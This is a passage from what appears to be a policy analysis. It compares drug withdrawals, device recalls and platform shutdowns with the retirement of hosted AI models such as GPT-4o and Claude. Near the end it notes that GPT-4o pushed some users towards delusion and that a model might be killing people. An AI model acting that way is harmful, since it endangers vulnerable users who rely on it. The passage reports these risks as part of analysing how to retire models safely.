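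It is unclear how far the removal has gone. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Huamani wrote in late September that the appeals ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, so the removal was apparently unfinished more than three weeks after the original deadline. Replacement may have been slower than officials expected, or the lawsuits may have given departments a reason to wait.

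There is also no public evidence that the cut-offs caused an operation to fail or hurt anyone. Lin describes the damage as lost business, worried customers and people afraid to speak out. She also noted that the government had shown no harm from her injunction in five months, but this is evidence about the risk of keeping Claude and doesn't show how much harm losing it caused. To measure that harm, the agencies that blocked Claude overnight would have to publish how long their work took and how many errors they made, both before and during those four weeks. The military's results will probably stay classified.

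## Drugs withdrawn from patients who relied on them

Researchers know much more about the effects of losing a drug than about the effects of losing an AI model, because prescriptions, brain scans and deaths are recorded. Many people who lost the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab became ill again within months. When the UK withdrew the painkiller co-proxamol, hundreds fewer people died of poisoning with it, and doctors prescribed other painkillers instead. Patients whose doctors cut or stopped their long-term opioids had more overdoses and mental-health crises, but it is unclear how much of the increase the cuts caused.

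### Natalizumab, 2004 to 2006

People with relapsing multiple sclerosis (MS) have attacks of symptoms such as weakness or numbness, which can leave lasting disability. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, was about twice as effective as existing drugs at preventing these attacks, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of trial results.

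In February 2005, Biogen Idec and Elan took their drug natalizumab off the market and stopped giving it to trial patients. Three people who had taken it had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection, and two had died. The virus that causes PML lies dormant in many healthy people. Natalizumab appears to weaken the immune response that controls the virus, according to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*.

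Nobody knew at that point how many more cases would appear. Researchers checked the people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found no new cases. The FDA's advisers then voted unanimously to bring the drug back, and it returned in June 2006, sixteen months after the suspension.

Fewer patients could now get natalizumab. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes it as a drug for people with relapsing MS who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients had to take it without other drugs that affect the immune system. Biogen Idec could supply it only through a programme called TOUCH. The FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan* describes the programme as designed to measure and reduce the risk of PML and to help patients make an informed choice. FDAnews (2006) reported that the FDA expected the drug to cause more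 deaths and called its decision "rare".

An article from the University of Nebraska Medical Center shows why some patients accepted that risk. Jane Fallon's MS had relapsed after a period under control. She could no longer write with her right hand, could hardly walk, and had few treatments left to try. She was happy to hear that natalizumab was available again. The article doesn't say that she had taken it before, but a suspension also harms people like her who would have started a drug while it was unavailable.

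### Weighing the infection against the relapses

The medical journal NEJM put an early estimate of the risk of PML at about 1 in 1,000 patients, rising sharply after two or three years of treatment. The risk turned out to be higher, at about 4 in 1,000, according to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*. The paper reports that 70 to 75% of those infected survive, which means roughly one death per 1,000 patients.

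*Course of relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis before, during and after natalizumab* (2011) reviewed patients' charts and found an average of 0.52 confirmed relapses per patient per year before treatment, 0.08 during it and 0.35 after it stopped. Comparing against the rate before treatment probably exaggerates natalizumab's benefit, because people tend to start a strong drug after a bad year. Measured against the rate after stopping, the benefit is about 270 fewer relapses for every 1,000 patients in each year they took the drug.

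It is not obvious how to weigh 270 relapses against a share of one death. Someone who is losing the ability to walk may accept a risk that someone with mild symptoms would refuse. Allowing the drug back with restrictions is therefore better than banning it or selling it without restrictions.

Natalizumab's return also let doctors learn which patients were most at risk of PML. The disease affects about 0.07 in 1,000 patients who have no antibodies to the virus, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*. For patients with antibodies, the risk over six years is 17 in 1,000, or 27 in 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. A blood test can therefore separate patients whose risks differ by a factor of several hundred. Researchers identified these risk factors by following people who took natalizumab after 2006.

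That knowledge came from serious harm to patients. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases of PML by June 2015. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticizes the programme because some doctors did not test for the antibodies, and those who did had no duty to report the result to the company or the patient. Bringing a product back with restricted access protects people only to the extent that the checks on who gets it work.

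### What happened to patients who stopped

In *Disease activity return during natalizumab treatment interruption in patients with multiple sclerosis*, O'Connor, Goodman and colleagues (2011) used the 2005 suspension as a natural experiment, following 1,866 trial patients who lost the drug. Relapses increased soon afterwards and peaked between four and seven months, whether or not patients took another MS treatment. But their disease did not become more active than it had been in trial patients who received a placebo.

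Everyone in that study lost natalizumab, so there was no comparison group that kept it. In *MS disease activity in RESTORE*, Fox, Cree and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 175 patients who had gone a year without a relapse on natalizumab to three groups. About a quarter kept taking it, a quarter received placebo infusions without knowing it, and half switched to one of three other treatments, which they chose with their neurologist. The interruption lasted 24 weeks, and patients had a brain scan every four weeks. The table covers the 167 patients whose results the researchers could evaluate.

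| Treatment during the interruption | Patients | Disease active again on scans | Had a relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab | 45 | 0% | 4% |
| Placebo | 41 | 46% | 17% |
| Interferon beta-1a | 14 | 7% | 29% |
| Glatiramer acetate | 15 | 53% | 27% |
| Methylprednisolone, a steroid | 52 | 40% | 15% |

Overall, 19% of the patients who stopped natalizumab had a relapse, compared with 4% of those who continued. Too few patients took each of the three substitutes to rank them, and interferon looks best on one measure and worst on the other. None clearly prevented relapses. Doctors put 50 patients back on natalizumab early because their disease had returned. At the last visit, after 24 weeks back on the drug, only one patient in the whole study had an active lesion.

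Biogen Idec paid for the trial and had an interest in showing that patients should keep taking its product. But the specialists who read the scans did not know who was getting which treatment, so bias is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 46%. The trial may underestimate the danger of stopping, because most patients whose scans showed active disease went back on natalizumab before they had any symptoms. This probably prevented some severe relapses, and patients in 2005 could not restart the drug in the same way.

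Neurologists also worry about rebound, in which a disease comes back worse than it was before treatment. Relapses after stopping don't prove rebound, since they may only mean that the original disease has returned. In the RESTORE trial, 13% of patients had more than five active lesions on at least one of their six scans, compared with 7% before they had ever taken natalizumab. But the earlier figure came from a single scan per patient, and six scans are more likely to include one from a month when the disease was unusually active. *Radiologic MS disease activity during natalizumab treatment* (2015) concluded that most patients did not get worse than they had been before treatment.

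Some smaller studies did find signs of rebound, and a minority of patients became very ill. Another trial tested whether people could safely stop natalizumab after at least five years on it with no sign of active disease. *Quantification of γδ T cells and HLA-DR+ NK cells* reports that the researchers stopped recruiting patients on ethical grounds after severe relapses among the first 15. So rebound is probably uncommon, but stopping was not always safe, even after years without active disease.

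### Co-proxamol, 2005 to 2007

Co-proxamol combined paracetamol with the opioid dextropropoxyphene. An overdose could stop breathing or the heart, and the lethal amount was not far above a normal dose. From 1997 to 1999, 766 people in England and Wales killed themselves with it, about one in twenty of all suicides. British regulators also doubted that it relieved pain especially well.

In January 2005, the UK medicines regulator announced that co-proxamol would lose its licence at the end of 2007. Until then, doctors were not to start new patients on it and were to switch existing patients to other painkillers, starting with ordinary paracetamol or ibuprofen. Patients who found it difficult to change could keep getting prescriptions. Users had almost three years' notice and several well-tested substitutes.

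*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) tracked prescriptions and deaths through 2010. The table shows suicides, accidental deaths and deaths of undetermined intent in which the person had taken only one of these drugs, with or without alcohol.

| Year | Stage | Deaths from co-proxamol | Deaths from seven other painkillers |
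|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the announcement | 230 | 233 |
| 2005 | Phase-out | 157 | 254 |
| 2006 | Phase-out | 81 | 287 |
| 2007 | Phase-out | 61 | 209 |
| 2008 | Withdrawn | 34 | 257 |
| 2009 | Withdrawn | 26 | 267 |
| 2010 | Withdrawn | 10 | 257 |

Deaths from co-proxamol were already falling before 2005, so Hawton and colleagues compared later deaths with the number expected had that trend continued. They estimated that the withdrawal prevented 25 deaths per quarter (95% interval 12 to 38), or 600 deaths over the 24 quarters from 2005 to 2010, including about 500 suicides.

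Some of those people might have died from another drug instead. Prescriptions for six other painkillers rose 15% above their expected level, and deaths from the seven painkillers in the table were 8 per quarter above trend (−7 to +24). Hawton and colleagues reasonably describe this as no significant increase. But if the withdrawal did cause 8 extra deaths per quarter, they would offset about a third of the benefit, and 24 would offset nearly all of it.

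The total number of suicides did not fall, but a reduction of 21 per quarter would have been too small to detect. About 1,130 people died by suicide each quarter, and the interval around the estimated change ran from 81 fewer deaths to 104 more. A recession that began in 2008 may also have affected the total. Hawton and colleagues could not check whether more people used methods other than poisoning, but they argue that this is unlikely to have mattered much because people often prefer a particular method. On balance, the withdrawal probably saved several hundred lives.

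Much less is known about patients for whom nothing else worked as well as co-proxamol. There were evidently some, because doctors kept prescribing small amounts after 2007, presumably outside its licence. The study counted prescriptions and deaths but did not measure pain, so someone who switched to paracetamol and slept badly for years afterwards would appear in its figures as a successful substitution.

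### What the phase-out cost

The long notice period also did harm. From 2005 to 2007, 299 people in England and Wales died from co-proxamol alone, compared with 70 in the three years after the phase-out. If the drug had been withdrawn immediately and deaths had fallen to the later rate at once, up to about 230 more people would have been saved. The real number would have been lower, because many people would still have had tablets at home.

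Ireland withdrew the same drug, sold there as Distalgesic, more quickly, in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* found that hospitals saw 84% fewer deliberate overdoses involving it in the next three years than in the three years before. In England and Wales, suicides involving co-proxamol fell by 62% during the phase-out. The comparison favours a fast withdrawal, but it compares hospital visits in Ireland with deaths in England and Wales. Irish sales of other prescription painkillers of the same type rose by 48% between 2005 and 2006, so many Irish patients also moved to a substitute. It is unknown whether they suffered more than British patients, who had longer to adjust.

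### Stopping long-term opioids

Opioids such as oxycodone can cause addiction and fatal overdoses, and there is little evidence that they help with long-term chronic pain. In 2016, US guidelines recommended lowering the dose when the harms outweighed the benefits. Some states and health systems responded with strict limits for nearly all patients, including those who had taken the same dose for years without trouble.

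Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, studied nearly 1.4 million patients of the US veterans' health service. About 800,000 of them stopped taking prescribed opioids during the study, and 2,887 of all the patients died from an overdose or suicide. The table gives the hazard ratio, which is the death rate among people who had stopped divided by the rate among similar people who had not. The last column comes from Oliva and Trafton's (2023) presentation of the same study in *Data and Design*.

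| Time on opioids before stopping | Hazard ratio for overdose or suicide | Deaths per 100,000 patients in the first 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 1.67 | 20 |
| 31 to 90 days | 2.80 | 40 |
| 91 to 400 days | 3.95 | 58 |
| More than 400 days | 6.77 | 104 |

The longer people had taken opioids, the more dangerous the period after stopping seemed to be. Even in the last group, about one patient in a thousand died in those first 25 days. Death rates also rose just after people started opioids. In both cases, the rates fell over three to twelve months.

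Gradually lowering the opioid dose, known as tapering, was also associated with harm. Psychiatric News' *Opioid Tapering Associated With Increased Risks of Overdose, Mental Health Crises* (2021) summarizes a *JAMA* study in which Alicia Agnoli and colleagues followed 113,618 patients who had taken a stable, fairly high dose for at least a year. For every 100 patients followed for a year, there were 9.3 overdoses or episodes of withdrawal after tapering, compared with 5.5 without it, and 7.6 mental-health crises, compared with 3.3. Patients did worse if they started from a higher dose or tapered faster.

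### How much of the harm did stopping cause?

A doctor who discovers that a patient is also buying heroin may stop the prescription that day. If the patient dies of an overdose a month later, the heroin may have caused both the death and the doctor's decision. This confounding can make stopping look far more dangerous than it is. In Agnoli's study, the patients who tapered had more overdoses, drug problems, depression and anxiety beforehand. The researchers adjusted for what their data recorded, but insurance claims don't record why a doctor lowered a dose. Oliva and colleagues also lacked data on the reasons for stopping, and warned against assuming that stopping caused the deaths.

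Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, imitated a randomized trial using the records of 199,836 people on stable opioid doses who showed no signs of misuse. They made three copies of each patient's record and assigned one each to staying on the same dose, tapering and stopping abruptly. When a patient's actual prescriptions departed from a copy's assigned strategy, the researchers dropped that copy from the analysis and gave more weight to similar patients who remained. Only people who survive long enough can complete a taper, which can make tapering look safer than it is, and this design avoids that bias.

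The differences were now much smaller. Over about eleven months, 0.96% of patients on a stable dose had an opioid overdose or a suicidal crisis, compared with 1.10% of those who tapered and 1.28% of those who stopped abruptly. The rate was 0.15 percentage points higher with tapering than on a stable dose (95% interval 0.03 to 0.26), and 0.33 points higher with abrupt stopping (−0.03 to 0.74). The difference for abrupt stopping could be due to chance, since few patients had stopped that way.

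These results suggest that confounding explains much of the sevenfold risk in Oliva's study, but perhaps not all. Larochelle and colleagues excluded the people most likely to come to harm, and insurance claims miss anyone who died without reaching medical care. They found that tapering added 0.39 points of risk for people on the highest doses, but detected no added risk for those on the lowest. One would expect this pattern if losing the drug does more harm to people who depend on it more.

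In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) compared 19,377 patients with themselves before and after a taper, which avoids some of the differences between people. Overdoses and mental-health crises were each more than 50% more frequent one to two years after the taper began than before it. However, the same result could occur if patients' health was already getting worse.

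Other studies found benefits from tapering. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* linked tapering within the first three months to fewer overdoses among people who had only recently begun long-term, high-dose treatment. In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* linked stopping to more overdoses. It linked tapering to fewer overdoses, but only among people with an opioid use disorder who were not receiving medication for it. The studies suggest that coming off opioids early and slowly is safer than stopping suddenly after years of use, although none was a randomized trial.

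In April 2019, the FDA (2019) warned doctors not to stop opioids abruptly in patients who were physically dependent on them. It had received reports of severe withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide, and noted that some patients might turn to heroin. It advised cutting the dose by no more than 10 to 25% every two to four weeks, and pausing if the patient got worse. If each cut is a share of the original dose, stopping completely takes about two to nine months.

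Patients also need support during those months. The veterans' health service requires a team from several specialties to review very high-risk patients who have stopped opioids. Oliva and Trafton report that such reviews reduced deaths over the next four months by 22% among very high-risk patients who were still taking opioids. This finding does not show whether the reviews help as much after patients stop.

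### What carries over to AI models

The outcomes of these withdrawals depended largely on the substitutes. Co-proxamol's replacements relieved most patients' pain well enough for doctors to prescribe them, and were less deadly in overdose. Natalizumab's replacements left many patients ill. Hawton and colleagues had to count deaths from the substitutes as well to find out whether people were safer after co-proxamol was withdrawn. A similar study of GPT-4o's withdrawal would need to count crises among its former users on every model they adopted, including other companies' models.

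A provider could easily copy the rule against starting new patients on co-proxamol by closing an old model to new users months before closing it to everyone, so that nobody else comes to depend on it. But a long phase-out is a poor choice when the model itself may be killing people, as the 299 deaths during co-proxamol's phase-out show.

A restricted return is also possible for AI, since providers usually keep a model's weights. In June 2026, the US government similarly let selected organizations use Mythos 5 before Fable 5 came back. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it limited access to paying users, but this didn't separate the users GPT-4o was helping from those it was pushing towards a delusion. A neurologist can confirm that a patient has MS, has tried other drugs and has no antibodies to the virus, but OpenAI had no comparable way to check its users.

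The biological effects of stopping a drug have no direct counterpart in software. A body adapted to opioids reacts to their absence with sweating, vomiting and pain, and tapering works partly by giving the body time to readjust. People who lose an AI companion can suffer grief, but there is no evidence that they go through similar physical withdrawal. A provider therefore can't use the FDA's schedule of cuts to decide how to ration a chatbot. Character.AI's two-hour daily limit for teenagers resembled a taper, but nobody has tested whether it made the ban easier to bear.

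Losing an AI model can also cause a kind of rebound, leaving a person worse off than before they had it, for instance because they lost a skill while using it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. But practice may restore a skill, whereas an MS relapse can permanently damage the brain. A drug can also linger in the body after the last dose, while a hosted model stops working as soon as the provider turns it off. In the RESTORE trial, no patient's scans met the criteria for active disease until 12 weeks after the last dose, which gave doctors time to act.

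The opioid studies also show a problem that could affect studies of AI withdrawals. If a provider restricts a model for users who seem to be in crisis, those users will probably do worse than others even if the restriction has no effect. A provider retiring a model for cost reasons could avoid this problem by running a version of the RESTORE trial. It could let a randomly chosen group of consenting users keep the old model for six more months, then compare their work, sleep and mood with those of users who had moved to the new one.

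## Medical devices and online platforms that lost support

Patients run out of a withdrawn drug within weeks, but they still have a withdrawn medical device and may have to decide whether to keep using it. Millions of people with sleep apnoea faced that decision in June 2021, when Philips recalled their breathing machines before it could replace them. Many used the machines less, though later studies found no link between them and cancer.

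More than 350 blind people lost repairs and upgrades for a retinal implant when its maker ran into financial trouble. Users of Parse and Insteon, two online platforms that closed, fared better than the implant users because they found ways to run the platforms without the original company.

### Why Philips recalled its breathing machines

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the airway collapses during sleep. A CPAP machine keeps it open by pumping air through a mask. Philips used polyurethane foam to make its CPAP machines quieter, and put the same foam in some ventilators, which help people breathe or breathe for them. The company found that the foam could crumble into particles, which users might inhale or swallow, and could release harmful chemicals. Heat, humidity and cleaning with ozone made this more likely.

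Philips announced the recall on June 14, 2021, seven weeks after it had mentioned the problem in a report to shareholders. There was little evidence of harm. *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* (Belkora, Fields and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1,300 users had complained in 2020, roughly 0.03% of the total. Eleven of them had symptoms that needed treatment, such as headaches and sinus infections, but the complaints included no deaths or hospital stays. Philips (2026) later said that it had limited data and assumed the worst case.

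Philips could have started collecting data much earlier. Darroch (2026), in *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, reports that the company had suppressed complaints and warnings about the foam for five years before the recall. If it had acted on the first warnings, it might have had a new foam and a stock of replacements ready by 2021.

The recall covered machines made since 2009. Darroch puts the number at 5.5 million and the FDA (2024) puts it at 15 million. The FDA's figure may be higher because it includes old machines that people no longer used.

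### Conflicting advice

Philips told CPAP users to "discontinue use" and work with their doctor to find another treatment. It told those with no alternative to ask their doctor whether the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks. It told people who needed a ventilator to stay alive not to stop using it before talking to a doctor.

Two weeks later, the FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* (2021) instead advised CPAP users to talk to their doctor first, and listed continuing to use the recalled machine as one option. Australia's regulator went further and warned that stopping suddenly "could have an immediate detrimental effect on patient health", according to *Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* (O'Rourke, 2026). By mid-November, after pressure from doctors, Philips had added a line to its website telling CPAP users to consult their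 physician.

The doctors were worried because untreated sleep apnoea itself raises the risk of accidents, strokes and depression, among other things. Robbins, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 136 sleep clinicians in 2022 for *Quantifying the impact of the Philips recall on patients with sleep apnea*. They found that 62% had recommended continuing with the recalled machine and only 9% had encouraged patients to stop.

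Many patients heard about the Philips recall before any doctor could advise them. When asked where patients had first learned of it, clinicians most often named the news. In March 2022, nine months after the announcement, the FDA ordered Philips to notify every user because the company's earlier efforts had been inadequate.

### How many patients stopped treatment

The best measurements come from Austin Health, an Australian health service that provides subsidized CPAP machines to people on low incomes. All of its machines came from Philips at the time, and none of the patients could afford to buy or hire another. O'Rourke describes a study of 368 patients there. They averaged about 48 breathing interruptions per hour, so most were probably at serious risk without treatment.

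In the six months after the regulator's notice, average use fell by 1.33 hours a night (95% interval 1.11 to 1.55), from 5.56 hours to 4.23. About 76% of patients used their machine less and 23% used it more. Of those who cut down, 6.1% stopped completely, which is about 17 people, or 4.6% of the whole group.

That is not far above the normal rate. *Obstructive sleep apnea*, a study of more than a million French CPAP patients, found that 6.9% stopped during 2018, an ordinary year. At that pace, about 3.5% would stop in six months. The Australian study may have missed some people who stopped, because it included only patients with usable data from both periods. Still, the recall seems to have led many of these patients to use the machine less, but few to abandon it.

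O'Rourke also gives an effect size of 2.14 for the fall in use, which would be enormous. This measure, Cohen's *d*, is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which is how much the change varied between patients. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.15 hours, so the effect size should be around 0.6, and the 2.14 is probably the standard deviation reported by mistake. An effect of 0.6 is still substantial, but the study had no comparison group, and the pandemic could have changed how people slept and used their machines.

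Patients who cut down on using their machine tended to be older and to have milder apnoea, while those who used it more had more severe apnoea. Some may have weighed the risks sensibly without a doctor's help. Average use stayed above four hours a night, the usual threshold for adequate treatment, though more hours generally bring more benefit.

Clinicians surveyed by Robbins and colleagues reported that 26.5% of patients had stopped treatment, nearly six times the Australian share. Part of the gap could be real, because Philips' advice to stop may have carried more weight where no regulator was urging patients to continue. But the clinicians were reporting on their patients' behaviour up to a year and a half after the recall, and those who had the most trouble with it may have been more likely to answer the survey.

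Nobody has established how many accidents, strokes or deaths followed the recall. In the survey, 91.5% of clinicians said that the recall had affected their patients' health and well-being, and 83% said that it had affected patients' trust in medicine, but these answers are impressions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) cited research on people who had given up CPAP as a reason for patients to continue treatment, but that research did not look specifically at users of Philips machines.

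### Waiting for a replacement

In September 2021, Philips said it planned to finish repairing and replacing the machines within about twelve months. By late August 2022, it had shipped more than 1.1 million new machines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and was promising 90% of replacements by the end of the year. Clinicians surveyed between June and November reported that over a third of their patients were still waiting.

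Patients could not easily tell how long the wait would be. Philips' website gave a figure of 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits", but in April 2023 the FDA pointed out that this included kits the company had sent to its own repair centres. Buying from a competitor was also difficult, because CPAP machines were on the FDA's shortage list from September 2021 to July 2023.

Some of the repaired machines had new faults. Philips had given certain CPAP machines duplicate serial numbers, which could lead to the wrong settings or no treatment. In some ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the air inlet. In May 2026, almost five years after the recall, Philips was still repairing or replacing ventilators.

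Replacement machines were scarce, so the order in which people received them mattered. Philips planned to serve people in the order they registered, which favours those who hear the news early and are comfortable with online forms. The US veterans' health service had identified 725,145 people who probably had a recalled machine, and its ethics centre considered allocating replacements by lottery, by clinical need, or first come, first served.

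The health service ranked patients by need. The highest priority went to patients who had other illnesses and current symptoms linked to the machine, or whose machine was over five years old, had visible particles in it, or had been cleaned with ozone. People with moderate or severe apnoea and other illnesses but no symptoms were second, and people with mild apnoea, no other illnesses and no symptoms were third. Medical records could not show whether someone had cleaned the machine with ozone or seen black dust in the tube, so the service invited patients to discuss this with a sleep specialist.

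Belkora and colleagues, who helped run this response, did not test whether it improved health. They recommend that health systems stockpile devices for emergencies and write contracts that hold manufacturers responsible for supplying the patients with the greatest need, although both measures cost money even in years without an emergency.

### How dangerous was the foam?

From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to foam breaking down in its breathing machines, none involving an injury. Over the next two and a half years, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 reports of deaths, according to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). Most of the increase probably came from people who had heard about the recall and were looking for its effects, since the foam can't have become thousands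 of times more dangerous in that time. The FDA warns that such reports generally can't show what caused an illness.

Studies with a comparison group are more informative. In *Association between a recalled positive airway pressure device and incident cancer*, Kendzerska, Pendharkar and colleagues (2024) followed 231,692 people in Ontario who had started treatment between 2012 and 2018. A quarter of them had a machine that Philips later recalled, and the rest had machines from other makers. The groups were similar, and the researchers weighted the data to remove most of the remaining differences.

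Over a median of 6.3 years, users of the recalled machines developed cancer at almost the same rate as users of other machines (hazard ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.89 to 1.06). About 74 in 10,000 users of other machines developed cancer each year. The upper end of the interval would mean 6% more, or four or five extra cases a year. Sleep Review describes a smaller French study of 4,447 patients that also found no link. Some cancers take longer than six years to appear, so neither study rules out a later effect.

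Other illnesses have received less attention. *There Was Something in the Air* (Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey, 2025) describes a lung disease that disappeared after the patient stopped using one of the machines. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to call the foam harmless. Philips says its tests with independent laboratories, including extra tests the FDA requested, found that the sleep machines are unlikely to cause appreciable harm. It is still testing the ventilators.

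The company settled users' claims for €1.1 billion without admitting liability. In November 2026 it announced a further €288 million settlement with the US government.

In hindsight, most CPAP users would have been better off using their machines until replacements arrived, unless they had symptoms or saw debris. Philips could not be sure of that in June 2021. But doctors already knew untreated apnoea was dangerous, so the regulators' advice to talk to a doctor before stopping was better even on the evidence of the time.

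### A retinal implant without a maker

The Argus II was an implant for people blinded by retinal diseases. It did part of the work of the eye's light-sensing cells and let users see crude patches of light and dark. More than 350 people worldwide had one when its maker, Second Sight, abandoned it, according to Fierce Biotech. The company began phasing out the implant in 2019 and nearly collapsed in 2020.

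Ross Doerr received his vision implant in 2019 and remembered seeing Christmas tree lights that winter. Early in 2020 he learned that he could get software upgrades that might improve his vision further. When he heard rumours of trouble, he phoned his vision therapist at Second Sight, who told him the company had just laid off the staff. *IEEE Spectrum* (2022) reports that the therapist added, "By the way, you're not getting your upgrades." According to Patient Safety Learning, Doerr said the company never contacted its patients about its financial difficulties.

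Some implants kept working after support ended, but users lost upgrades and repairs, so any later fault could permanently end their artificial sight. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in a New York subway station when her implant beeped and shut down, and the patches of light she had relied on for four years vanished (Science Friday). Science Friday does not attribute the failure to the end of support, but someone whose implant failed after 2020 had no maker to repair it.

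A failed implant is much harder to replace than a failed CPAP machine. The user would need eye surgery, and another company would have to make a suitable replacement.

In February 2022, Second Sight planned to merge with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug-delivery implants. Futurism reported that there were no plans to support people with the Argus II, although a merger can preserve support if the new owner wants the old product. None of the reports from that month describes a successor taking over repairs or upgrades.

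Nobody has measured what the 350 users lost, and the accounts come from the few who spoke to journalists. Even so, of the four cases, this is the clearest example of people losing something they could not replace. No safety problem forced the company to act quickly, and it could have phoned all 350 users at little cost.

### Parse, 2016 to 2017

Parse ran the back end of mobile apps, the part on a server that stores users' data and answers the app's requests, for developers who did not want to build it themselves. Facebook bought Parse in 2013, announced in January 2016 that it would shut it down, and gave customers a year to leave.

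ADTmag's *Facebook Shutting Down Parse Back-end Service for Mobile Development* (2016) describes the two-step migration that Parse offered developers. Developers first used a migration tool to copy their app's data into their own database. Parse kept handling the app's requests during this step but used the new database, so users noticed no interruption. Developers then installed Parse Server, open-source software that did most of what Parse had done. The app itself needed only small changes.

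Separating the two steps made mistakes easier to find. If something broke after the data moved, the developer knew the new database was probably the cause, because nothing else in the system had changed.

Parse Server also gave developers shared software that they could maintain together. By the time Parse closed, 134 people had contributed to it and others had made more than 3,000 copies to adapt, according to InfoQ (2017). These figures indicate interest in the software but don't measure how many apps survived. Apps whose owners did nothing probably stopped working, and nobody could recover their data afterwards.

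Parse's closure was well planned, but it still left customers with work to do. Galizia wrote on the programming site freeCodeCamp that beginners had used Parse to avoid learning how to build a back end, and suddenly had twice as much to learn. They could move to a similar service such as Google's Firebase, but for an app already in use this was "a lot of unwanted work". The free software saved developers from rewriting their apps, but they still needed someone to run the servers.

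### Insteon, 2022

Insteon sold switches, lights and other smart home devices. Its servers went offline without notice in mid-April 2022. Clarendon (2022), in *Customers Rage as Smart Home Company Insteon Shuts Down Services Abruptly*, notes that the company's latest blog post was titled "We're Keeping the Lights On" and that its status page still showed everything online three days after the shutdown.

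Customers eventually learned that Insteon had been looking for a buyer and that a sale it expected in March had fallen through (Rogerson, 2022, *Insteon shuts down leaving smart home users stranded*). The company must therefore have known for weeks that it might have to close. It may have kept quiet to avoid scaring off a buyer, but its customers lost the chance to prepare.

Insteon's devices continued to communicate with one another over the home's own network, so the description of them in news reports as "bricked", or made useless, was an exaggeration. People lost the phone app, voice control, the ability to set up their hub (the box that coordinates the devices), and automations such as turning on the porch light at sunset.

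Some customers got these functions back almost immediately. On the day the servers failed, a customer posted in *Insteon (the company) is dead... can the hub be redirected?* (Jacques, 2022) that his free home-automation software could still control his devices. Within days, Home Assistant (2022), a similar project, published instructions for connecting an Insteon hub to its own software, which doesn't depend on any company's servers. This mainly helped people who were comfortable setting up such software, while everyone else was left with an app that didn't work.

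Insteon's servers came back about two months after the shutdown. Review Geek reported that apps and voice control were working again, at first without explanation, and advised owners to set up their devices for local use in case the servers failed again. Insteon then announced that a group of customers had bought the business, according to *Insteon smart homes resurrected as abruptly as they were bricked* (2022).

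Insteon's rescue depended on luck as well as enthusiasm, because some customers had enough money to buy the company and nobody had yet dismantled it. In April, a family that relied on Insteon for heating or security could not have counted on either condition.

### Which of these problems a hosted AI model shares

The four groups of users differed most in what still worked after the company acted.

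| Case | Warning to users | What they lost | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | None before the recall | A machine they could trust, often for a year or more | The recalled machine, at some risk |
| Argus II | None from the company, by one user's account | Repairs, upgrades and expert help | The implant, until it failed |
| Parse | One year | A hosted back end, and any data they had not moved | Most of the same functions on their own server |
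| Insteon | None | App, voice control and automations, for about two months | Devices on the home network |

Hosted AI models are most like Insteon's servers, since one company can switch them off for everybody. But users of a hosted model don't keep a working system at home, as Insteon's customers did. Developers of AI products can copy Insteon's design by making the basic functions work without the model. For example, a note-taking app could keep saving and searching notes when the model that summarizes them is gone.

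A provider or a government could also repeat Philips' mistake of recalling a product before a replacement is ready. The wait would usually be shorter for AI, because replacing a model doesn't require making millions of new devices. It could still be long if the replacement needed official approval or there was too little computing capacity to serve everyone. In that case, prioritizing users by need, as the veterans' health service did, would be better than a queue, though a provider knows much less about its users' needs than a doctor does about a patient's.

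After the Philips recall, patients with severe apnoea could keep using their machines despite the advice to stop, and many did so with their doctor's support. Users of a hosted model would not have that choice, because when the provider turns it off, everyone loses access, including the people who need it most. Withdrawing a hosted model is therefore much more effective than a recall against a real danger, but it does more harm if the danger turns out to be small.

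Parse's customers could keep their apps running because the company released its server code. For an AI model, the equivalent would be releasing the weights, since software for running models is already widely available. Naming a newer model as the successor, as OpenAI usually does, is more like telling Parse's customers to switch to Firebase, which may be a better product but still requires them to migrate. Released software helps only people who can run it, as parents found with OpenMoxie.

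A buyer is less likely to rescue most AI models. Insteon's customers could buy the business because it had failed and its owners wanted to sell, and Character.AI found a bidder in similar circumstances. OpenAI was financially healthy when it retired GPT-4o, and had no reason to sell a model that shared much of its technology with models it was still running. Users of a small companion app might be able to organize a purchase if the company goes bankrupt, but they would also need access to the model. If the app had rented its model from a larger provider, that provider could still retire it.

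## Ways to withdraw a model with less harm

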